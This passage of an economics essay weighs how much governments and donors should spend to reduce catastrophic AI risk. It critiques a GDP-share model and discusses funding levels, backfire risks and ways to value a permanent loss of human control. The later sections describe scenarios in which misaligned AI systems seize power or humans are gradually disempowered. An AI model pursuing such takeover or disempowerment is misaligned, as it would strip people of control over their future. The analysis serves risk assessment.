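| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
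| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Value of life of $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

The best share of GDP to spend can fall when spending becomes more effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the best share is lower than in the baseline, because a smaller budget already achieves most of the reduction. A further variation, which places some value on one future generation, raises the share to 29.5%.

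Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing five of the assumptions at random from the ranges given earlier. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs where the best level was zero fell to 12.8%.

The main figures have stayed the same across versions. The 15.8% and 8.3% results appear in the version Jones circulated in January 2025, and the August slides repeat the baseline assumptions and simulation results. The published version, in the book *The Economics of Transformative AI*, extends the period of danger in its abstract from the next decade to the next "decade or two" but keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts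 that 1% at more than $310 billion a year for the United States and quotes Jones as saying he can't tell exactly what the right number is.

### The level of risk at which spending starts

If even the first dollar brings back less than a dollar, the best amount is zero. In the model this happens when

αN × φ × δ₀ × βV/u′(y) < 1.

Setting the left side equal to 1 and solving for δ₀ gives the lowest risk at which any spending is worthwhile. In his illustration, Jones approximates αN as ξT, which is 5, and rounds the value of surviving to 120 years of consumption. The break-even risk is then 1/(5 × 0.5 × 120), or about 0.33%. With the exact value of αN, 6.93, it is about 0.24%. The ξT approximation is good only when ξ is small, and the results in the table all use the exact term.

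Both figures are thresholds for the initial risk, before any spending, like the ones homeland security analysts calculate. They are not break-even reductions. The initial risk matters in Jones's model because he assumes that a given sum removes a fixed fraction of the existing risk, so doubling the risk doubles the reduction each dollar buys.

Someone who rejects the assumption about percentages can't use the 0.24% figure. Research could barely reduce a 5% risk, while a cheap fix could eliminate a 0.1% risk that comes from one specific fault.

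### Counting all ten years of spending

In the baseline results, the programme's total cost exceeds its total benefit. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of income. Jones estimates that people would pay 0.6 years of income to remove *all* of the removable risk, and the programme removes only two-thirds of that risk. In dollars, the programme costs about $88,000 of consumption per person. It lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $25,000 at $7.5 million per life.

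The mismatch arises because Jones uses two different units of time. He treats income over the whole ten-year period as 1 when he sets the effectiveness of spending, so one year's GDP is 0.1. But he treats one year's consumption as 1 when he sets the value of life, which gives 180. A life is worth only 18 when measured in ten-year incomes, so the model overstates the value of survival relative to the cost of the programme by a factor of ten.

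Correcting this means dividing the value of life by ten, which raises the break-even risk tenfold, to about 2.4% with the exact effectiveness term or about 3.3% with Jones's approximation. Risk and value of life enter the equation only as a product, so the corrected answer for any risk is Jones's answer for a risk one-tenth as large. The figures for 5% and 10% in the middle column come from solving his equation for those risks.

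| Risk with no spending | Best share of GDP a year, Jones's equation | Best share with all ten years counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

The rough argument from $100,000 per person avoids this problem because it spreads one sum over the whole period, but it assumes the money removes the entire risk.

So, on its own assumptions, the model does not support spending at the baseline risk of 1%, but it does at the levels that many researchers report. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Those estimates are disputed. Lashkari lists possible biases, including the wording of the questions, and quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who objected that many of the questions came from an "existential-risk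 perspective". The estimates also may not refer to the next ten years, the period in the model.

The 2.4% threshold moves with the other assumptions:

- If a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the threshold is about 1%. If it would remove only 20%, the threshold is about 7%.
- At the HHS value of life for 2026, $14.1 million, it is about 1.7%.
- If a life is measured in years of GDP per person ($86,000) instead of consumption, it is about 3.7%. The model treats the two as equal, though the programme's cost is a share of GDP.
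- At a discount rate of 7% a year instead of 1%, it is about 4.2%.

### How effective the money is

The value of life has decades of research behind it, but nobody has measured φ or ξ. Jones's choice of 0.5 for each is a placeholder, and it does much of the work. He also gives a version of the first-order condition that shows this directly:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × (value of life in years of consumption).

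The elasticity η is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a plausible minimum. With a 1% risk and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the implied spending is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8% of GDP. The baseline model's solution has an elasticity of 0.275, more than twenty times as high. In Lashkari's comparison, an elasticity of 0.01 implies spending about $1,000 per person, while the baseline implies 16% of $86,000, or roughly $14,000.

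Counting all ten years reduces the 1.8% to about 0.18% a year, or some $56 billion for the United States. The full model gives zero at the same 1% risk because the two formulas make different assumptions about the first few dollars. With a constant elasticity, going from $1 million to $2 million cuts the risk by the same proportion as going from $100 billion to $200 billion, so early money is extremely productive and some spending is always worthwhile. In Jones's risk function, the first dollar has a modest, fixed effect, which is too small to justify spending it when the risk is 1%.

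That effect looks pessimistically small. With the baseline values and a 1% risk, the first $10 billion would lower the risk by about 0.0001 pp, less than a tenth of the 0.0015 pp needed to break even at Shulman and Thornley's cautious prices. A government that has spent little so far would probably fund the most promising research first, so its first $10 billion could reduce the risk by much more than the function implies. The corrected model is therefore a better guide to whether a country should spend several percent of GDP than to whether it should spend $10 billion.

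Other economists make very different assumptions about effectiveness. In *i think we will be ok*, a reply to the conference where Jones presented the paper, Gans argues that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that AI's economic value rules this out. If Gans is right, ξ is close to zero for research spending. Lashkari makes the related point that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops, so their cost would not appear in a separate safety budget.

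Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, is far more optimistic. Gan models an AI lab that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and making models more capable. In one scenario, customers give up services worth about two months of normal use, and the extra safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. This removes 44% of the risk for a small fraction of what Jones assumes it would take to remove a quarter. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario built on judgements about risk, so they are no firmer than Jones's. Gan's model also addresses when to spend, which Jones's single-period model cannot. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the future danger, so under Gan's baseline assumptions safety research should get more computing power relative to customers at the start than later.

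### The uniform distributions

The simulations vary the uncertain assumptions, but their results depend on the distributions Jones chose. He draws each uncertain assumption from a uniform distribution, which makes every value in the range equally likely. A risk between 1% and 2% is as likely as one between 0% and 1%, and there is only about a one-in-ten chance that spending a year's GDP would remove less than a tenth of the removable risk. Someone who thought the risk could as easily be one in ten thousand as one in a hundred would put far more weight on tiny values, and would find much more often that the optimal spending is zero.

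When any spending is worthwhile in this model, the best amount is usually large. The best share of GDP to spend is above zero in 66.9% of runs and at least 1% in 65.1%, so it falls between zero and 1% in fewer than 2% of runs. The overall average is 8.1% because about a third of runs are at zero and the rest average about 12%.

The time-unit problem also affects the simulations. In a rough calculation that uses the same distributions but counts the cost of every year, optimal spending is above zero in about 15% of runs instead of 67%. If the risk can be as high as 10%, it is above zero in about half of runs.

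A government has to choose one budget without knowing which run describes the real world, and the average of the best budgets is not necessarily the best budget. Whether the first dollar is worth spending depends on its average return over all the runs. With every year's cost counted, that return is about 50 cents if the risk ranges from 0% to 2%, and about $2.60 if it ranges from 0% to 10%. The result therefore depends on the upper limit on the risk, which Jones set at 2% to be conservative. Lashkari suggests that a government unsure of the probabilities might instead choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible ones. That would favour spending more if the higher risk estimates are plausible and spending reduces the risk.

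### One person standing for everyone

Because the model has a single decision-maker, whoever pays for safety also receives the whole benefit. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a published comment on Jones's paper, accepts that society should invest significantly but questions whether countries would. If one country pays for research that prevents extinction, every other country benefits without paying. If it restricts its own AI industry, others may take more risks to gain an advantage. Covid spending was different, since people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves.

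Chevalier also questions the model's assumption that society values avoiding extinction as the sum of all the individual deaths. She uses asteroids as a test case. By her rough estimate, the United States spent about $3 billion to lower the chance of a collision that would wipe out its population. The reduction was 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. With 340 million people, that saves about 4,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $750,000 each, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses. If the United States valued protection from AI at the same price, the break-even risk with all ten years counted would be about 24%.

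The $750,000 figure is better evidence of what governments will pay than of what safety is worth, because it probably doesn't reflect what Americans want. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 60% of respondents said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA and only 9% said NASA should not do it. People may want more protection but be poor at judging whether spending on a very unlikely event is adequate.

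Summing individual deaths may also understate how bad extinction would be. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out that people can partly insure against their own deaths by having children, who will outlive them. Extinction removes that insurance, so humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk dying. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) identify an effect in the other direction, which Jones's fixed discount rate of 1% leaves out. People who acknowledge a risk of extinction become more impatient, which weakens their incentive to prevent it.

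The planning model in *The Economics of p(doom)* produces even larger numbers than Jones's. In one case, AI brings 5% growth, a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a 1% risk of extinction after fifty years. With a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up about 15% of consumption every year to remove both risks. These payments continue indefinitely, come from an economy that AI is making much richer, and are certain to work. The 15% is therefore the most that complete safety would be worth, and a government would still have to find out how much safety the money could buy.

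## Checking how much risk the money would remove

Both present-person results above rest on effects that nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley expect their package to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points (pp), and Jones uses a placeholder for how much of the risk spending a year's GDP would remove. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, rules out randomised trials because nobody can run several copies of the world and fund safety work in only some of them. Researchers could at most test an intermediate step, such as by comparing people who narrowly won a place on a research fellowship with people who narrowly missed one. That might show whether the fellowship produces good researchers, but not whether their research makes a catastrophe less likely.

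### Counting the worlds in which a programme helps

Shulman and Thornley call their figure of a 0.1 percentage point reduction, or one imagined world in a thousand, "a low bar", and say their chapter lacks the space for a full defence of it. Their preferred figure of 0.5 percentage points is also a judgement.

One way to make such a judgement easier to check is to split it into steps and estimate the chance of success at each, which NunoSempere thinks is feasible but very speculative. Here is how it might go for a $10 billion research programme, using invented fractions and 100,000 imagined worlds:

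1. An AI catastrophe happens in 5,000 of them, which is a baseline risk of 5%.
2. In a fifth of those, or 1,000, the cause is a technical fault that research could have fixed.
3. In a fifth of those, or 200, the programme finds the fix in time.
4. In half of those, or 100, AI developers adopt it.
5. In half of those, or 50, nobody would have found the fix without the programme.

Fifty worlds in 100,000 is 0.05 pp, which is more than the 0.03 pp that a donor who counts only people alive today needs from $10 billion. But nobody knows the last four fractions well enough to tell a fifth from a tenth, and if each is really half as large, the programme helps in only about three worlds, or 0.003 pp. That is a tenth of the donor's threshold, but still twice the 0.0015 pp that the US government would need at Shulman and Thornley's cautious prices.

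*Dark Speculation* (2025) describes a more structured version, in which analysts write the story of a catastrophe and look for a point where someone could have changed the outcome. In its bioweapon example, a suspicious query prompts security agencies to search laboratories and perhaps warn subway passengers. The method makes clear what a measure is supposed to do, but it only works for catastrophes someone has thought of.

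### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

Researchers have very rarely asked experts how much safety measures would help, and the two best recent attempts don't include the measures' costs.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's reasoning and could revise their answers. Each expert estimated the probability of catastrophe by 2030 from the AI risks they knew about, out of 24 kinds, first under business as usual and then assuming that companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger. With those efforts, the average estimate was 8 percentage points lower, at 9%, for AI systems that pursue unintended goals, and about 10 points lower, at 12%, for dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design.

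A cut of 8 pp is 80 times what Shulman and Thornley assume for their whole package, but the survey covers much smaller catastrophes. In the survey, a catastrophe could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to institutions, while Shulman and Thornley's kills 5 billion people. The survey's experts expected mitigation to remove about half of each of these two risks. That proportion might carry over better than the absolute figures, but there is no evidence that mitigation would also remove half the risk of a disaster thousands of times larger. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations short because they worried that a figure such as a percentage of GDP would anchor the answers, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

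The other study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), is about specific safeguards. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong track records, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. Even with that capability, the estimate was only 0.4% if two safeguards were in place: AI companies kept their models' weights private and guarded against attempts to bypass safety features, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. So the median expert thought the two safeguards would undo about nine-tenths of the increase.

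These experts had a mixed record on related questions. Most of them thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. When a later trial tested whether language models improve people's laboratory skills, generalist forecasters predicted the results better than biosecurity experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*. Those forecasts were about what AI can do, and nobody has yet been able to check the forecasts about how well the safeguards work.

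### Current spending and diminishing returns

The effect of another $10 billion depends partly on how much the world already spends on AI safety. Older discussions often put this at less than $100 million a year. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020, and *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts the 2024 total at just over $100 million. Foundations alone now give many times that. The figures below come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants.

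| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Smaller funders | about $30 million | about $50 million |
| Total | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion |

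Many of these figures are best guesses. The estimate for Longview, for example, is twice the amount it moved in the first half of 2026. Some money also appears twice because funders give to each other.

Figures for governments and laboratories are less complete. DSIT, the British science and technology ministry, has budgeted £66 million for the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes (2026) reported that safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. That share can't be converted into spending without a dollar total, and it depends on what the company classes as safety.

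A $10 billion programme spread over ten years would have multiplied the 2024 total by about ten, but it would add a little over half to what foundations expect to give in 2026. If researchers tackle the most promising problems first, the same money now buys less risk reduction.

In a common model, each doubling of cumulative effort removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, uses 5%, the low end of a 5% to 10% range suggested in a forum comment, and writes of this effect that "nobody has measured it empirically". Hazem has since disowned some of the post's other numbers after a reader found errors in its risk estimates. Jones suggests a much lower minimum for the effect of spending, equivalent to about 0.7% per doubling.

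The table applies the three rates to an extra $10 billion, with a baseline risk of 5%. Foundations will have given about $2.4 billion over 2025 and 2026, so $3 billion is a reasonable low estimate for the total to date.

| Already spent | Cut at 10% per doubling | Cut at 5% | Cut at 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 1.0 pp | 0.51 pp | 0.07 pp |
| $30 billion | 0.21 pp | 0.11 pp | 0.014 pp |
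| $100 billion | 0.07 pp | 0.035 pp | 0.005 pp |

Going from $3 billion to $13 billion is slightly more than two doublings, while going from $100 billion to $110 billion is about a seventh of a doubling. The government's threshold of 0.0015 pp is below every figure in the table, but the donor's threshold of 0.03 pp is above some of them. At the lowest rate, the donor's money is worthwhile only if it is among the first to be spent.

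### Working backwards from the threshold

Because the effect is so hard to estimate, it can be easier to start from the break-even reduction and ask whether a programme could plausibly fall short of it. For the $1.8 billion that foundations expect to give in 2026, the donor's threshold is about 0.005 percentage points, or a 1-in-18,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the grants are a waste when only present lives are counted has to believe the grants' chance of preventing a catastrophe is lower than that.

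NunoSempere offers another check, based on the largest project humanity could realistically organise. It would employ 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduce the risk of a catastrophe from 100% to zero. This would cost about $3 billion per 0.01 pp, with a range from $400 million to $23 billion. If a measure costs more than this per 0.01 pp, even a project of that size could not use it to eliminate the risk, so NunoSempere would reject it as grossly inefficient. The donor's break-even price is about $3.3 billion per 0.01 pp, close to that limit, which suggests that reasonably good projects should cost less than the break-even price. But the argument assumes that the project would succeed.

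Prices that funders say they would pay for risk reduction don't show how much risk the money would remove. One answer NunoSempere collected was $100 million to $1 billion per 0.01 percentage points. A grant-maker can set such a threshold without knowing whether any project meets it.

### Average effects and overlapping measures

NunoSempere also estimates the cost of past safety research, guessing that the AI safety community has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%. Dividing the community's cost by that reduction gives between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per 0.01 pp. At the higher price, $10 billion would buy 0.08 pp. At the lower price it would buy more than 50 pp, which is more than the entire risk on most estimates. Even if the lower price is right for past spending, the next $10 billion may achieve less per dollar, because the early money may have paid for the best people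 and the easiest discoveries. A break-even calculation depends on the effect of the extra money, which the average would overstate if returns are falling.

Adding up the effects of separate measures causes a similar problem. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) favoured several layers of defence against AI-assisted biological attacks, including safeguards on AI models, screening of DNA orders, monitoring, and preparations to limit the damage. Suppose the risk is 1% and two of these layers would each halve it if used alone. Each removes 0.5 pp by itself, but if they fail independently, the two together remove 0.75 pp, so the second adds only 0.25 pp. If both stop the same attacks and miss the same ones, the second adds nothing. Adding can also underestimate the combined effect, since monitoring, for example, may achieve little until somebody also pays for a team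 that can respond to what it finds.

### Spending that raises the risk

Safety spending could achieve nothing, but it could also make a catastrophe more likely. Commenting on Hazem's post, Michael Dickens argues that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. Dickens also suspects that work on current models crowds out research that would matter more for far more capable ones. NunoSempere suggests that warnings that AI could become extremely powerful may attract people who want that power. Members of the rationalist community, which overlaps with AI safety, were involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

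A programme that speeds up AI could add risk. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of experts for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2100. The median was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If the whole 8 pp gap is due to speed, a programme that makes the rapid scenario 1 pp more likely, and the slow one 1 pp less likely, adds 0.08 pp of risk. A shift of about 0.4 pp would cancel the 0.03 pp reduction that the donor needs. This probably overstates the effect of speed, since a world with rapid progress would differ in other ways too. The panel's catastrophe could also be much smaller than one that kills most of humanity.

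Suppose a programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by some amount r and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is

0.6r − 0.4r = 0.2r,

which is only a fifth of the hoped-for reduction. To reach the donor's 0.03 pp on average, the programme would have to cut the risk by 0.15 pp when it works. The government's 0.0015 pp becomes 0.0075 pp. If the possible harm is twice as large as the possible benefit, the sum is 0.6r − 0.8r, and the programme raises the risk on average.

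The 40% is only an illustration, but some people use similar figures. According to a commenter on Hazem's post, the default settings in a model by the research group Rethink Priorities give a small AI alignment project a 96.4% chance of making no difference and, if it does make one, a 30% chance of doing harm. If the harms and benefits are of equal size, the project's expected effect is 40% of what it would be if the project could only help. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is more pessimistic, and thinks the hard part of working on AI safety is having a positive effect at all.

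None of these figures comes from a measurement, and the risk of backfiring varies with the type of work. Screening DNA orders would do little to speed up AI developers, while research that makes models more reliable at following instructions might speed them up a great deal. NunoSempere considers interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, relatively unlikely to do harm. A government could reduce the risk by choosing among such programmes, and it might learn more by funding a small one before a large one.

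### Uncertainty when more people count

Uncertainty about the effect isn't a reason to treat it as zero. A 1% chance of cutting the risk by 3 pp, with no effect otherwise, gives an average cut of 0.03 pp, which is just enough for the donor. But that average depends on the 1% estimate, and the true chance could easily be 0.1%.

A single number also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes a die with one starred side, two blank sides and three that nobody has seen. The known sides suggest a one-in-three chance of a star, but the true chance could be anything from one in six to four in six. Lohn argues that this kind of ignorance dominates estimates of AI risk. An expert who gives a 25% probability of catastrophe might have strong evidence for that number or almost none. Lohn proposes assessing the strength of the evidence for and against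 an outcome separately. The same approach applies to a claim that a programme will cut the risk by 0.1 pp.

Counting future generations lowers the break-even probability but doesn't show whether the money would reduce the risk. If future lives raise the stakes a millionfold, the donor breaks even at about a 1-in-3.3-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. It is easy to believe that $10 billion would change the probability of catastrophe by more than that, but much harder to know whether it would raise or lower it. A programme that raises the risk on average also does a million times more expected harm when the stakes are a million times larger. A donor who counts only people alive today has to judge both the size and the direction of the effect. The size hardly matters if the donor counts everyone who might ever live, but the evidence about the direction is no better.

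## Valuing a permanent loss of human control in which nobody dies

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that an AI catastrophe kills people. Many estimates of AI risk also include disempowerment, a permanent loss of human control over the future that could leave everyone alive. A VSL measures only the value of preventing deaths, so multiplying it by the combined probability of extinction and disempowerment values disempowerment as if it killed everyone.

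### What AI researchers estimated

The best-known combined estimates come from the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Respondents estimated how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 10% in the version of the question about humans being unable to control AI and 5% in the other two versions. The means were between 14% and 19%. A researcher who expected everyone to die and one who expected people to live on under AI rule could give the same answer. No version was about extinction alone, but the caption above the results describes them as probabilities that AI causes human extinction.

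Other surveys mix outcomes too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a Harvard event asked their audience almost the same question and got a median answer between 40% and 60%. The catastrophes in Saeri and colleagues' expert survey included "the collapse of democratic norms or privacy", according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

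The mistake matters most when a calculation depends on the level of risk, as Jones's does. With all ten years of costs counted, his model supports spending 8.3% of GDP a year if the risk of extinction is 5%. If half of that 5% is really disempowerment that leaves people alive today no worse off, the risk used in the model should be 2.5%. That is barely above the 2.4% threshold for any spending, and the best level of spending falls to about 0.6% of GDP a year.

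Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that one kind of disempowerment, in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, would kill about half of everyone alive in expectation. This comes from explicitly rough estimates that such a takeover has about a 25% chance of causing extinction, and that about a third of people die in the other 75% of cases. AI systems with no concern for humans would probably kill them as a by-product of industrial expansion. But keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources such systems could eventually reach, so even slight concern might be enough. One reader replied that the chance of even slight concern is no more than 10–15%, which would make the expected death toll much higher.

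### From comfortable dependence to coercion

Humans could also lose control without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people's work. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour. If AI can do nearly all of that work better and more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge will lose out to companies that don't. States that live on taxes from AI profits will have less reason to keep their citizens content. A government could tax those profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed their work.

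In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today. Crime falls, public services improve and elections continue. But politicians rely on AI to write and interpret the laws, and protest stops working because the state can predict and prevent it. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until necessities become unaffordable, or the state turns totalitarian and treats its citizens as a threat. Kulveit and colleagues think this outcome could end in extinction.

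*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a stricter test for permanence, under which handing decisions to AI does not count as permanent disempowerment while people can still realistically take them back. This restriction may be important because, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out, gradual scenarios assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. If mass unemployment or unrest interrupted that progress, people might recover control before the loss became permanent.

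Writers also disagree about how bad life would be. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI, compares the future to oil states such as Venezuela and Saudi Arabia, whose governments are funded by oil and don't need their citizens' labour. It claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where oil money has paid for public jobs and services for a population with little political power, so the comparison allows for a future in which people are comfortable but dependent, as well as one in which they are poor. *How to Count AIs* (2026) is more optimistic, because people could still vote, tax AI systems, and ban them from critical sectors. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would still matter once the state no longer needed the voters.

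### Adding disempowerment to the formula

Let D be the probability that a person alive today dies in an AI catastrophe, and P the probability that the person survives but lives under permanent disempowerment. Let h be the share of the value of remaining life that disempowerment takes away. The expected loss, measured in lives, is

D + h × P.

If h is 0, disempowerment does not harm the survivors, and if h is 1, it is as bad for them as death. The value of h could be above 1 in the worst coercive outcomes. Someone who loses all influence and is later killed counts only under D.

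A programme breaks even when

(cut in D) + h × (cut in P) = C / V.

To match what a donor could achieve through health charities, the $10 billion programme has to deliver the equivalent of a 0.03 pp cut in everyone's risk of death. Suppose it cuts the risk of death by 0.01 pp and the risk of disempowerment by 0.04 pp. It breaks even when 0.01 + 0.04h = 0.03, which gives h = 0.5. Adding the two cuts without weighting them would give 0.05 pp, well above the 0.03 pp needed. If h is 0.2, the programme delivers the equivalent of only 0.018 pp, and a donor should pay no more than $6 billion for it.

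For a government, h matters much less in this example. At Shulman and Thornley's cautious prices, $10 billion of AI spending breaks even if it lowers each American's risk of death by slightly less than 0.001 pp. The programme lowers that risk by more than ten times as much, even before counting disempowerment.

The value of h matters more when fewer of the people affected die. The table gives the value per person of a 0.05 percentage point cut in the combined risk, assuming a VSL of $10 million. Treating the whole cut as prevented deaths would give $5,000 in every case.

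| Share of affected people who die | h = 0 | h = 0.2 | h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $4,500 | $4,600 | $4,750 |
| 50% | $2,500 | $3,000 | $3,750 |
| 10% | $500 | $1,400 | $2,750 |

A programme can also lower h. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path on which AI displaces workers until they can't afford to survive, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come from meeting people's needs. If P is 5%, a legal guarantee of income that lowered h from 0.50 to 0.49 would be worth 0.05 pp, even though it wouldn't make disempowerment less likely.

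### The money values in *The Loss of Control Playbook*

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, puts money values on scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. It reviewed 130 works and found 40 such scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough to price. Four of its estimates show the range.

| Scenario | Estimated loss | How they priced it |
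|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | Average of total world wealth and Posner's value for all human lives |
| Engineered pandemic that kills 25–35% of people | $120 trillion | $50,000 per death |
| Decades of economic dislocation | $16.7 trillion | A 15% fall in world GDP |
| AI email assistants that make people anxious | $6.3 billion a year | Medical costs |

The extinction figure is the average of world wealth, $487 trillion, and Posner's estimate of $600 trillion, which also values each life at $50,000. The Department of Health and Human Services now uses a value about 280 times higher. At $50,000 per life, $600 trillion corresponds to 12 billion people, but Stix and colleagues assume a population of 8 billion for the pandemic, which would make extinction cost $400 trillion. The average is also hard to interpret because it combines the value of property with the value of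 lives.

Stix and colleagues put disempowerment outside the scope of their report because it is so uncertain. But one of the four scenarios they value as extinction comes from a paper by Dung about permanent disempowerment, which he defines as humanity never again being able to determine its own future. Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form this would take, so valuing it as extinction fits his argument. Using the same value for an outcome that people survive amounts to assuming that h is 1.

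Economic impact is a poor measure of comfortable disempowerment. Output and wealth could both rise, which would make the estimated loss zero or negative. The email scenario has a similar problem on a small scale. Stix and colleagues assume that 2.74 million more American adults develop an anxiety disorder, and they count $2,305 in medical costs for each but nothing for the anxiety itself.

### Ways to estimate h

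h has no accepted value. Stix and colleagues suggest two alternatives to money that could supply one: a health rating between 0 and 1 for each person, and a measure of wellbeing.

Health economists use ratings in which 0 is as bad as being dead and 1 is full health. If disempowerment moved the average person from 0.9 to 0.8, h would be 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. But these ratings cover things like pain and mobility. A healthy person who lost all political influence would score the same as before, so the method would put h near zero if people were dependent but comfortable.

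Life satisfaction should capture more of the loss. Suppose people rate their lives at 7 out of 10 on average, a life rated 2 is no better than being dead, and disempowerment lowers the average to 6. People then lose one of the five points between 2 and 7, so h is 0.2. But people get used to their circumstances, and they might report being satisfied again after a few years even if they had lost something important.

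The loss of income is easier to price. Jones values 40 years of remaining life at 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 years of consumption for each year of life. Combined with his assumption about how fast the value of extra consumption falls, this gives

h = (1/c − 1) / 4.5,

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level.

| Consumption compared with today | h |
|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.67 |
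| Half | 0.22 |
| Four-fifths | 0.06 |
| Double | −0.11 |
| Ten times | −0.20 |

The formula fails for severe poverty. At 18% of today's level, or about $10,000 a year for the average American, h reaches 1, which implies that such a life is no better than death. But billions of people live on less and clearly value their lives.

None of these methods measures the value of freedom itself. Researchers could ask people what share of their income they would permanently give up to keep a say in how they are governed. An answer of 20% corresponds to the four-fifths row, where h is 0.06. Researchers could also ask for the highest chance of immediate death people would accept to avoid living without political freedom. An answer of 10% gives an h of 0.1.

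People's behaviour gives mixed evidence of how much they value a say in how they are governed. Some have risked their lives in uprisings against dictators, but they are an unusual group, and many were acting for their children or their country as well as themselves. Millions of workers have moved for better pay to Gulf states where they cannot vote, but they can go home, which nobody could do after a permanent and worldwide loss of control.

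A monetary value for political freedom would also be useful for assessing much less extreme outcomes than a permanent loss of human control. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute estimated a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Humans might still run those governments, so humanity would not have lost control, but an ordinary citizen might lose about as much as if it had.

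People also give up income for control over their own lives. Some self-employed people, for example, could earn more working for somebody else. Giving up 10% of consumption to be one's own boss implies an h of about 0.02 for losing that independence. But that independence is control over one's working day, which people might keep under comfortable dependence and would certainly lose under coercion.

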